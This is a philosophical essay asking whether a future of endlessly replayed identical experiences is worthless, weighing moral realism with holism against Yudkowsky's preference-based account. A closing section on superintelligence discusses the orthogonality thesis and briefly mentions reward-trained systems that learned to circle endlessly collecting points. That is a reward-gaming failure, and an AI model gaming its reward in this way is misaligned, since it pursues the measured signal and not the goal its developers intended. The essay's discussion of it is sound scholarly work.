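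What a word refers to is separate from how it came to refer to it. Surveyors could have given the name "Everest" to another peak, but the mountain we call Everest would have been just as high. Similarly, "good" may refer to varied futures only because of what humans care about, but varied futures would still be good if humans had cared about something else. Philosophers call a term whose reference stays fixed like this a *rigid designator*, and several have read Yudkowsky as treating "good" as one. In a later post, *By Which It May Be Judged*, he says he doesn't see it that way. He argues that someone who hears the word "numbers" and thinks of geometry has attached the sound to a different subject, without saying anything false.

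On Yudkowsky's account, the replay future is bad because it is repetitive, and human preferences explain why repetition counts against a future. He can therefore agree with a realist that the replay future would be bad even if everyone liked it, though he must reject the realist's claim that a contented replayer has overlooked something about value.

### Worthless by whose values?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines *value fragility* as the claim that, if two agents' values on reflection differ slightly, a future optimised very intensely for one agent's values will by default be quite low in value according to the other's. The definition therefore judges the future from a particular agent's point of view. An agent's values on reflection are roughly the consistent set it would endorse after an ideal process of thinking things through, and Carlsmith admits that this idea has serious problems.

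The replay future is then an instance of a more general case. A is the mind without boredom, B is a human who wants variety, and "nearly worthless" is the score B gives. Nothing in the definition makes B's score the true one. I think this is the clearest way to state the preference explanation, because it makes clear whose standard "worthless" depends on.

In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), Carlsmith suggests why a small difference might matter so much. Two standards can agree across a familiar range of choices but disagree when someone searches far beyond it for the best possible outcome. The human and the mind without boredom would buy tickets for the same concert if they had one free afternoon, but if they had a billion, they would agree about hardly any of them. Carlsmith doesn't treat this as a proof, and thinks much more needs to be said about when and why the standards stop agreeing.

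If A and B differ only slightly, the claim should hold in both directions, so A should think poorly of B's favourite future. The replay example doesn't support this. The mind without boredom adds up the value of each experience, so if varied experiences are on average 80 per cent as good as the best one, it scores the varied future at 80 per cent of its own favourite. The human may score the replay future at less than 1 per cent of theirs. A mind that wanted only cheesecake would rate the human future much lower, but it differs from humans in far more than lacking a taste for novelty.

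### Holism without realism

Someone can accept organic unities without accepting Moore's realism, though the two are easy to confuse because he held both. Realism is the view that value does not depend on what anyone wants, while holism, the view behind organic unities, is that a part's contribution to value depends on the other parts. A person can consistently accept either view, both or neither.

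| | Value atomism | Value holism |
|---|---|---|
| **Realism about value** | A realist who adds up pleasures | Moore |
| **Value depends on preferences** | Adding up the desires fulfilled at each moment | Preferences about a whole life or history |

A realist who adds up pleasures thinks the replay future is excellent and people who dislike it are wrong. Chappell treats classical utilitarianism, which adds up happiness, as a standard example of atomism. Someone who adds up momentary desires also has to praise the replay future, but because its listener gets the music he wants, for a total of 10 billion units of fulfilled desire.

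Parfit's success theory is the model for the remaining combination, though Parfit was a realist. The theory is about what makes a life go well for the person living it, and a realist can believe that getting what we want is objectively good for us. It belongs in the bottom row only if we add that nothing would be good or bad if nobody cared about anything.

The commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* who wanted to value the whole sequence of strawberries, blueberries and bananas was proposing a preference of this sort. Suppose a woman planning two days of fruit assigns a value of 10 to strawberries on both days, 10 to blueberries on both days, and 13 to one day of each. If she valued a plan by adding up its days, each day would be worth 5 and the mixed plan would be worth 10. The extra 3 comes from the combination. The mixed plan is therefore an organic unity in Moore's sense, based only on what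 she wants. Decision theory can represent her preferences because an outcome can be a complete history.

Someone who concludes that the replay future is worth less than the sum of its replays has a reason to be a holist, but not yet a reason to be a realist. Two holists could agree on the score of every possible future, yet one could think the scores are true whatever anyone wants while the other thinks they record human preferences.

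### People who are content with repetition

The economist Robin Hanson asked whether *In Praise of Boredom* described human boredom or only Yudkowsky's. He had in mind people who are happy to keep winning in the same way. They like getting a new car every year and a promotion every two years, but he thinks they want these as signs of status and don't expect to learn anything from them.

If Hanson is right, people who seem to want novelty often want something else, such as status. A man whose high standing was permanently secure might be content to keep his old car. One commenter replied that such people's lives vary more from year to year than they seem to from a distance, and that they would find anything nearly as repetitive as a video game unbearable. He also suggested that novelty may be a "far" value, which people hold about distant or abstract matters but which shows less in how they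 spend their days.

That suggestion helps the preference explanation, because few matters are more distant than how all the galaxies are used until the end of time. A man can eat the same breakfast for forty years and still be appalled by the idea of a universe that contains nothing else. Both preferences can be sincere, because one is about his mornings and the other is about the universe.

People who have thought about endless repetition and don't mind it are a harder test. Another commenter saw no reason not to collapse into "orgasmium", matter arranged to produce nothing but pleasure, once we had met our obligation to prevent suffering elsewhere. Carlsmith reports that various friends hold values that allow repeating the best experience over and over, though he adds that he moves in strange circles. He says that if they would still hold those values on reflection, they are in effect "paperclippers"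 relative to Yudkowsky. They would fill the universe with something Yudkowsky considers worthless.

Counting present preferences gives an awkward result when people disagree. Suppose nine people in ten reject the replay future and the tenth welcomes it. We can let the majority decide, but then the value of a future could change because one group had more children than the other. Or we can say that the future is nearly worthless by the standard of the nine and excellent by the standard of the tenth, and that nobody is mistaken.

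The ten might come to agree after reflection. In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky points to how much psychology humans share, and doubts that any present disagreement about values is unresolvable. Carlsmith calls strong convergence a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He suggests that even utilitarians who agree about nearly everything might disagree, after reflection, about exactly which pleasure is best, and each would then want to fill the galaxies with something the others thought second-rate. If everyone did converge, it might be on the view his friends already hold.

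A lack of convergence would cause Yudkowsky a further problem. He thinks that when two people argue about what is right, each is approximating what they would believe if they knew all the facts and had a million years to think. If he and Carlsmith's friends would reach different conclusions, they are not arguing about the same thing, just as humans and Pebblesorters are not. Yet when one person calls an eternity of the best experience wonderful and another calls it pointless, they seem to contradict each other, and would still seem to if a psychologist proved that they would never agree. Yudkowsky could reply that they are really fighting over what to do with the galaxies, and people can fight over that without disagreeing about any fact.

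People who want variety and people who are happy with repetition might also share the available resources. A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* noted that people who enjoy bowling and Mario Kart need far fewer resources than people who want ever more complex games, and asked whether it would be fair to give each group half. Lovers of variety could lose very little. In the simple model with 1,000 kinds of experience, a varied future with a million units of well-being is worth 999.0, and one with half a million is worth 998.0. They would give up half the resources but lose only about 0.1 per cent of the value, while people who count every replay would get half the value they could have had. This works only if lovers of variety eventually gain little from more resources, and if they consider the replays worthless rather than bad.

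Hanson later made a wider complaint in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*. He objects to the argument that we must prevent powerful future creatures changed by selection or training from existing because we can't predict what they will want. Some people answered that AI might change faster than our other descendants. He replied that values also change fairly fast through culture, and that he doesn't see why speed in clock time should matter.

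The taste for novelty could fade gradually, without anyone taking a pill or hearing a decisive argument. Over ten thousand years, each generation might grow up slightly more settled than its parents, until people would happily live through one experience forever. People alive then would think nothing had gone wrong, but by the preferences of people alive today, nearly everything would have. Yudkowsky would have to decide whether so slow a drift, in which each generation might approve of the next, is more like being persuaded or being drugged. Ord raised the general problem with him in 2008. A person might approve of the values she will hold later and, once she holds them, approve of still later values that she would not have approved of originally. Ord asked whether two good changes had then added up to a bad one.

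## Realist holism compared with the preference explanation

A realist about value can reply to Ord's puzzle that each change in what people care about moves them closer to or further from the truth about value, and that many small steps away can add up to a great loss even if every generation approves of the next. Yudkowsky can also keep a standard fixed while people's values change, but he has to take it from what humans care about, whereas the realist thinks the standard would exist even if nobody had ever cared about anything.

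To condemn the replay future, a realist has to be a holist as well. Her combined view, *realist holism*, is that variety, or a whole that contains it, is good whatever anyone wants. The argument for it has three premises:

1. The replay future is nearly worthless.
2. It would be nearly worthless whatever anyone wanted or felt.
3. The best explanation of this is that variety, or the varied whole, is good in itself.

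Anyone who accepts all three has a reason to prefer realist holism to the preference explanation.

### Could the realist be the one who is wrong?

Hedonists deny that the replay future is nearly worthless, and so do the friends Carlsmith mentions. The realist can make a weaker claim instead, that some varied future is better than every replay future of the same length. Far more people believe this claim, and it is enough to establish holism. A convinced hedonist will deny even this, and the realist has to say that the hedonist is mistaken.

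Realists have to say that somebody is mistaken in every moral dispute, but that person could be the realist herself. Suppose a woman thinks about the replay future for a million years, knowing all the facts, and still wants variety as much as ever. On the preference explanation, she now knows that the replay future is bad by her own standard, and no other standard could overrule it. If realism is true, she could have reasoned without error and still be wrong, because the hedonist might be right. So realists are less entitled than their opponents to be confident that the replay future is poor.

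### Humans edited to love replays

Realists usually support the claim that preferences make no difference with a thought experiment in which a drug makes everybody love replays. Most people who imagine this think the resulting future would be as poor as before, and realists conclude that its poverty doesn't depend on what anyone prefers.

But the people imagining the case haven't taken the drug, and Yudkowsky's fixed standard leads to the same verdict as the realist's. Street calls fixing a standard by people's actual attitudes "rigidifying", and she doesn't count views that rely on it as realist. Other creatures could fix their own use of "good" by their own attitudes, and no standard outside both groups would show that either was mistaken.

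The case of the edited humans therefore doesn't favour either view. The realist needs the stronger claim that the replay future would be bad by a standard that doesn't come from anyone's attitudes. Accepting that claim means accepting realism, so it can't persuade anyone who doubts realism.

The realist can reply that people mean the stronger claim. Nobody who calls the replay future bad adds "by the standards of creatures like me". But people can mean something that turns out not to exist, as sailors did when they reported mermaids and meant real women with tails.

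### Aliens who count every shade

*In Praise of Boredom* describes aliens who are refreshed by a pixel in a new colour. They are a better test because their standard differs from ours and nobody has tampered with them. They admire a future of recoloured game levels that humans find dreary, and the question is whether they are mistaken or merely different from us.

On the preference explanation, they merely differ from humans, as the Pebblesorters do. Street would say the two groups are talking past each other, whereas a realist thinks at least one of them is wrong.

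The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Moore describes a thought experiment called moral twin earth. Suppose a distant planet has lakes full of some liquid other than H2O, and its people call that liquid "water". When they say that water isn't H2O, they don't contradict us, because their word refers to something else. Now suppose they also apply the word "good" to different things than we do. If they call something good and we say it isn't, we do seem to contradict them. So "good" apparently doesn't work like "water". Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised the thought experiment to challenge realists who identify goodness with some natural property, but it is just as much a problem for anyone who thinks human attitudes settle what humans mean by "good".

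Moore had used a similar argument in 1912. If "this is good" only reported the speaker's approval, one person could report approving of a thing, another could report disapproving of it, and both could be right. The American philosopher C. L. Stevenson later answered that moral judgements express feelings instead of reporting them, and that feelings can conflict without either being true, as when two fans cheer for opposite teams. Moore at first conceded that this view was as likely to be true as his own. He soon withdrew the concession and said he couldn't imagine why he had made it.

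Stevenson's answer supports the reply that humans and aliens are only fighting over what to do with the galaxies. But suppose the aliens died out a billion years ago and left only an inscription praising a future of recoloured levels. Nobody is competing for anything, yet a human who reads the inscription may still feel it is wrong.

How strongly she feels this probably depends on how strange the aliens are. If they draw finer distinctions than humans do, it is easy to dismiss the difference as sharper perception. If they praise one identical experience repeated forever, they seem to be missing something. The case favours realism to that extent, but it is evidence about how people use the word "good", and that use could rest on a false assumption.

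### Two worlds that nobody will ever see

We can also exclude preferences by imagining a world with no one in it to have them. Henry Sidgwick, a Cambridge philosopher of the generation before Moore's, thought that nothing is good except in relation to some consciousness or feeling. He wrote that nobody would think it rational to aim at beauty in nature that no one could ever contemplate. He thought that people who call beauty objective mean only that one standard of beauty holds for all minds, not that beauty exists apart from every mind.

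In Chapter III of *Principia Ethica*, Moore replies that he does think it rational to produce beauty that no one could ever see. He asks the reader to imagine a very beautiful world, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion, and then the ugliest world possible, a single heap of filth. Nobody has ever lived in either world or ever could. Moore still thinks it better that the beautiful world exist. He adds that we would have a duty to make the world more beautiful if we could do nothing better with our time. He admits that the beautiful world would be better still with people in it to enjoy it.

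The parallel for variety would be two lifeless galaxies, one with a billion different crystals and one with a billion identical ones. Few people care much which one exists. Moore lost confidence in his own case too. Later in the same book he wrote that beauty by itself may have no value, and by 1912 he held that every intrinsic good involves some state of consciousness.

Moore's change of mind barely weakens realist holism. In the version of the replay future with a billion separate listeners, nobody is aware that all the concerts are the same, just as nobody is aware of Moore's beautiful world. But every concert is an experience, so a holist can agree with Sidgwick that lifeless crystals don't matter and still think it matters whether experiences differ from one another.

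The two worlds don't help us choose between realism and the preference explanation, either. Sidgwick was as much a realist as Moore, and they disagreed only about which things are good. Someone who is not a realist can also prefer the beautiful world, since people have preferences about places they will never see. Moore even builds the worlds from his readers' tastes, telling them to put whatever they most admire into one and "everything that is most disgusting to us" into the other. The person comparing the worlds has human likes and dislikes, even though the worlds themselves contain no observers.

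### Do we want variety because it is good?

Realists also think that, when people are thinking well, they want variety because it is good, whereas on the preference explanation variety is good because people want it.

One might try to settle this by asking people. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, distinguishes two ways a woman called Alice might want to do what is best. She might be set on helping the poor and happen to believe that this is best, but would carry on even if she learned that something else was better. Or she might want to do whatever is best, and would switch if she learned she was wrong.

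Suppose an oracle that is infallible about value tells a lover of variety that copies count in full and that the replay future is the best one possible. If she wanted variety because she thought it was good, she should now start to favour the replays. If she still prefers the varied future, her preference didn't depend on that belief. Many people would probably hesitate, which suggests that their motives are mixed.

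Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson’s Good as Usual*, gives a reason to take the hesitation seriously. He argues that even if there are facts about what we ought to do, knowing them doesn't settle what to do. The woman can believe everything the oracle tells her and still ask whether to build it.

Moore's *open-question argument*, by contrast, counts against reducing goodness to preference. Moore thought that however certain we are of a natural fact about a thing, such as that it is pleasant or that we desire to desire it, we can still sensibly ask whether the thing is good. He concluded that being good can't just be having that natural property. Even if a survey showed that every human being would want a varied future after perfect reflection, someone could still sensibly ask whether a varied future was good. Critics reply that people could once sensibly ask whether water was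 H2O, even though water is H2O.

Street grants something to both sides. "Before life began, nothing was valuable," she writes. Then creatures appeared that valued things, and those that valued certain things tended to survive. In this broad sense, valuing came before value. But now that people have complicated sets of values, someone can come to want a thing because she recognises that it is good by standards she already holds. A man who has never thought about the far future might read about the replay case and discover that he cares about variety. He will feel that he has found out something that was true all along. Street can agree that it was, without accepting any truth independent of all human attitudes, so the feeling of discovery gives no special support to realism.

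### Where the taste for novelty came from

The remaining premise is that the goodness of variety best explains why the replay future is poor. The obvious objection is that biology explains why people think it is poor, whether or not they are right. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* claims that human boredom is a product of evolution, which raises a doubt about realism. If people like novelty because exploring helped their ancestors find food, it is hard to see why their liking it would be evidence of what a galaxy should contain.

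Street's "Darwinian dilemma" turns this sort of doubt into a general argument. She starts from the claim that natural selection has greatly influenced what humans value. Nearly everywhere, people think they have reason to stay alive, look after their children and return favours. They could in principle have thought the opposite, but creatures that saw danger as a reason to run towards it would have left few descendants. Selection mostly influenced values indirectly, by acting on simple inclinations, such as a chimpanzee's pull to help another that has groomed it. Inclinations like these later shaped people's considered judgements. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might feel that killing another man's infants was sometimes called for, and humans' considered morality would be very different.

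A realist has to say how these evolutionary pressures relate to the independent truths she believes in. If they are unrelated, natural selection could have led us to those truths only by luck, as wind and tide might happen to carry a boat to Bermuda. Most of our values would then probably be wrong. Careful reflection couldn't correct this, because people can only test some of their values against others, and the same pressures have shaped them all.

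Alternatively, evolution may have favoured ancestors who could grasp the truths. Street calls this the *tracking account*. She quotes Parfit's suggestion that natural selection may have favoured humans for their ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured cheetahs for their speed. As a scientific hypothesis, this competes with what she calls the *adaptive link account*, on which certain judgements spread because they made people act in useful ways, whether or not the judgements were true. For example, a mother who feels that she must feed her child will have more surviving children either way.

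Street thinks the adaptive link account is clearly better because it doesn't need the extra truths and it makes clear how the judgements helped. Noticing fires helps a creature survive because fires can burn it to death, but creatures don't physically encounter truths about value. The adaptive link account also explains judgements that many people now reject, such as that outsiders matter less than members of one's own group. The tracking account can't explain these, since it would imply that people make them because they are true.

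The taste for novelty seems to fit her pattern, because restless people would have found more food whether or not variety was good in itself.

The preference explanation avoids the dilemma. If value depends on what people care about, it is no coincidence that variety is good by the standards of people who evolved to care about it. But a realist hedonist can't use the dilemma to dismiss the value of variety but keep the value of pleasure. Evolution explains people's dislike of the feeling of a broken bone at least as well as their dislike of repetition, and Street argues that realism about the badness of pain fails too.

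### Enoch's harmony and Parfit's cheetahs

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, accepts that realists must explain why people's beliefs about value match the independent truths. He offers an evolutionary explanation, which assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Natural selection leads creatures towards beliefs that help them survive, so many of those beliefs will be true, even though their truth did nothing to produce them. The beliefs and the truths agree because both are connected to survival. Enoch calls this a *pre-established harmony*, like that of two clocks that show the same time because one person set them both.

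He needs only a loose match between our beliefs about value and the truth, since no realist thinks people are always right about value. He accepts that some luck remains, because evolution happens to favour something good. But he thinks one lucky coincidence is easier to accept than a separate one for every true belief. Critics may object that he assumes survival is good in order to defend our right to hold beliefs of that kind.

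Even if Enoch's explanation works in general, it is hard to apply to variety. Exploring helped people survive, and survival is good, so exploring was good as a means. It doesn't follow that a billion contented listeners in no danger would make a better world if they heard different music. Enoch's explanation works better for the belief that a child's life matters, since the child's survival is what he assumes to be good.

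Parfit's suggestion may better support the realist view of variety, because a general ability can be applied beyond the uses that first made it helpful. Our ancestors didn't need to know that there are infinitely many prime numbers, but people who could count and reason eventually proved it. A realist can say that humans likewise evolved to recognise reasons and later applied this ability to galaxies. Street would ask why recognising independent reasons should have helped anyone. Counting helps a shepherd notice that a sheep is missing, but it is harder to say how recognising a truth about value would have helped him.

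Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to a tracking relation are flawed, so realists can accept it. Boredom may well track something. On Yudkowsky's account of how it ought to work, it would track whether an activity can still teach the person doing it anything. But a person could track that fact about one learner and one activity without any idea of whether a universe of strangers ought to be varied.

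Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can accept one horn of Street's dilemma if a certain claim about value is true, and the other horn if it is false. He concludes that the dilemma gives realists no new worries. If he is right, a realist needn't give up her view because of Darwin. But someone who wants to know whether variety is good in itself still doesn't know whether that claim about value is true.

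Enoch also has an argument for realism that doesn't rely on explaining anyone's beliefs. As the philosopher Alex Worsnip describes it, we are justified in believing in irreducible truths about reasons because we can't do without them when we deliberate, just as we are justified in believing in electrons because our explanations can't do without them. Someone deciding how to use a galaxy seems to be looking for the right answer, and she would find it odd to hear that whatever she picked would be right. Defenders of the preference explanation can agree that she might pick wrongly, since on their view she could misjudge what she would care about after reflection.

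### Why variety is harder for a realist than pleasure

All realists have to answer Street's argument, but a holist has more to explain than a hedonist does. The holist has to suppose that humans have discovered both how much repetition matters and how different two experiences must be to count as different. If, for illustration, each question had ten equally likely answers and evolution had picked ours without regard to the truth, the chance that humans had both right would be one in a hundred.

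A hedonist can also say that she knows from her own experience that pleasure is good. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) quotes the philosopher David Pearce's claim that the axis of pain and pleasure "discloses the world's inbuilt metric of (dis)value". If that is right, any mind that feels pleasure and can examine its own feelings will find out what is good. Nobody can discover the value of variety this way, because the variety among a billion people's experiences isn't part of anyone's experience.

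The problem of grain also makes the holist's position look parochial. Most humans count a new symphony as something new but not a new shade of pixel, which is roughly what one would expect given human eyes and memories. It would be a suspicious coincidence if the objective standard matched the human one.

As Street points out, realists can treat attitudes as part of what they are judging. So a realist could hold that experiences are objectively varied when they differ in ways that matter to those who have them. The pixel-loving aliens would then have a rich civilisation, and humans who called it dull would be mistaken. This view is much less parochial, but it gives the realist a reason to welcome a future in which people have edited themselves to be fascinated by tiny changes of colour. Many holists would find that future almost as bad as the replays.

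She could also accept that the standard is vague, like the standard for baldness. Some men are bald even though no exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest.

Exact repetition avoids most of this difficulty. A billion performances that match in every detail are the same at every grain, human or alien, so the realist can say that the replay future has no variety between replays without knowing which grain is right. This makes the replay example unusually easy for her. Judging variety is harder when one note changes each time, and any real future would contain much more near repetition than exact repetition.

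A realist holist can accept Moore's view that intrinsic value depends only on intrinsic features. How much variety a whole future contains is an intrinsic feature of that future, even though whether a concert has happened before is not an intrinsic feature of the concert.

Tucker (2017) defends Moore's approach in *The Concept of Intrinsic Goodness* but reports that philosophers increasingly challenge it. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson holds that there is "no such thing as goodness", only being good in some particular way, as a toaster or a tennis player can be. Someone who agreed with her might ask what the replay future is supposed to be bad *as*. Tucker replies that she is attacking a general property shared by all good things, including good toasters, and that Moore's theory needs only intrinsic goodness.

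### Would a superintelligence notice its mistake?

A few recent writers on AI are hopeful about what a mind might do if it discovered the truth about value. Anyone who expects a superintelligence to recognize endless replays as a mistake needs something like realist holism, because on the preference explanation they aren't a mistake.

*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral realism is true, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to. The paper says humans and AI have only "a decent chance" of agreeing, because what those values are and how anyone discovers them are still open questions.

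If every copy of an experience really does count in full, a mind that discovered this and acted on it would fill the galaxies with replays, and it would be right to do so. Realism therefore favors people who love variety only if holism is also true.

The mind would also have to care about the value of variety. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, defends Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Critics object that a mind better than humans at all other reasoning should be better at moral reasoning too. Dung replies that the thesis is about what a mind wants, not what it can work out. A superintelligence could reason about the value of variety better than any human and still go back to its replays. Judged by its present goal, changing that goal would be a mistake, since it would lead to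 fewer replays.

People sometimes change their deepest aims after thinking about them, but Dung suggests that an AI's final goals may be more like the human drives for food and air, which nobody argues themselves out of. He also points out that developers train many AI systems by rewarding them, and can make a system very good at pursuing almost any reward they choose. Some systems trained on video games have learned to circle forever, collecting points, instead of playing the game as intended.

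Dung also discusses a more ambitious argument from Olle Häggström. Suppose that there are moral truths, that a superintelligence could know them, and that *internalism* is true. In its strong form, internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it. A superintelligence that judged that it ought to fill the galaxies with variety would then be motivated to do so.

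In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than other philosophers to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower.

Dung thinks that even philosophers who hold both views can't take much comfort from them. Internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. Internalists can allow that a professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice without feeling any pull to follow it. They say only that she isn't really judging that she ought to do these things. Similarly, if a superintelligence said that variety was good but kept replaying its one experience, internalists would conclude that it hadn't made a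 genuine judgement, but this wouldn't stop the replays.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the complete separation of intelligence from values, and calls stories about minds that turn the Earth into paperclips highly unrealistic. Dung leaves open a related possibility, that developers can't train a system to solve a wide range of difficult problems with just any reward. If broad ability requires a lasting taste for new things, capable minds will tend to have one, and the replay future becomes less likely. But this would follow from how minds learn, and would be true even if variety had no value.

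Humans might not act on the truth about variety either. *Convergence and Compromise* warns, much as Carlsmith does, that people who agree today may want very different futures once they have far more power. Forethought adds, in a reply to a reader of its newsletter, that even if moral realism is true, many or most people might not act on the right moral views.

An AI that came to value variety might at least give us evidence about which explanation is correct. If minds with very different origins all came to value variety, it would be harder to dismiss the human taste for novelty as an accident of evolution. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, proposes that an AI has an ethics of its own only if it can work out moral principles for itself, intend to act on them, and revise them when it finds that they conflict. By this standard, an AI that merely repeats what its designers rewarded doesn't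 have an ethics of its own.

But an AI that met Lu's conditions might still have learned to love variety from human books, and then its agreement would be no more independent than a child's agreement with her parents. Better evidence would come from a mind that had never encountered human opinions and gained nothing by exploring, but still concluded that a varied future was better. If it concluded the opposite, a realist could say it was mistaken, so the test is more likely to help realism than to harm it.

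### What each view explains, assumes and leaves open

| | Realist holism | Preference explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Explains** | Why people who praise replays seem to be wrong and not just different | How people came to care about novelty, and why their idea of variety suits human minds |
| **Assumes** | Some things are good whatever anyone wants, and evolved creatures can discover some of them | Value depends on what people care about, and their love of variety would survive reflection |
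| **Leaves unexplained** | How humans could know that variety is good in itself, and which differences count | Why people with different standards seem to contradict each other, and whose preferences decide when they differ |

Someone who believes that cruelty would be bad whatever anyone felt about it already accepts that evolved creatures can somehow know such things. If she adds variety to her list of goods, it becomes harder to explain how they know. The example of a billion contented listeners is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks that even cruelty is bad only because of what people care about.
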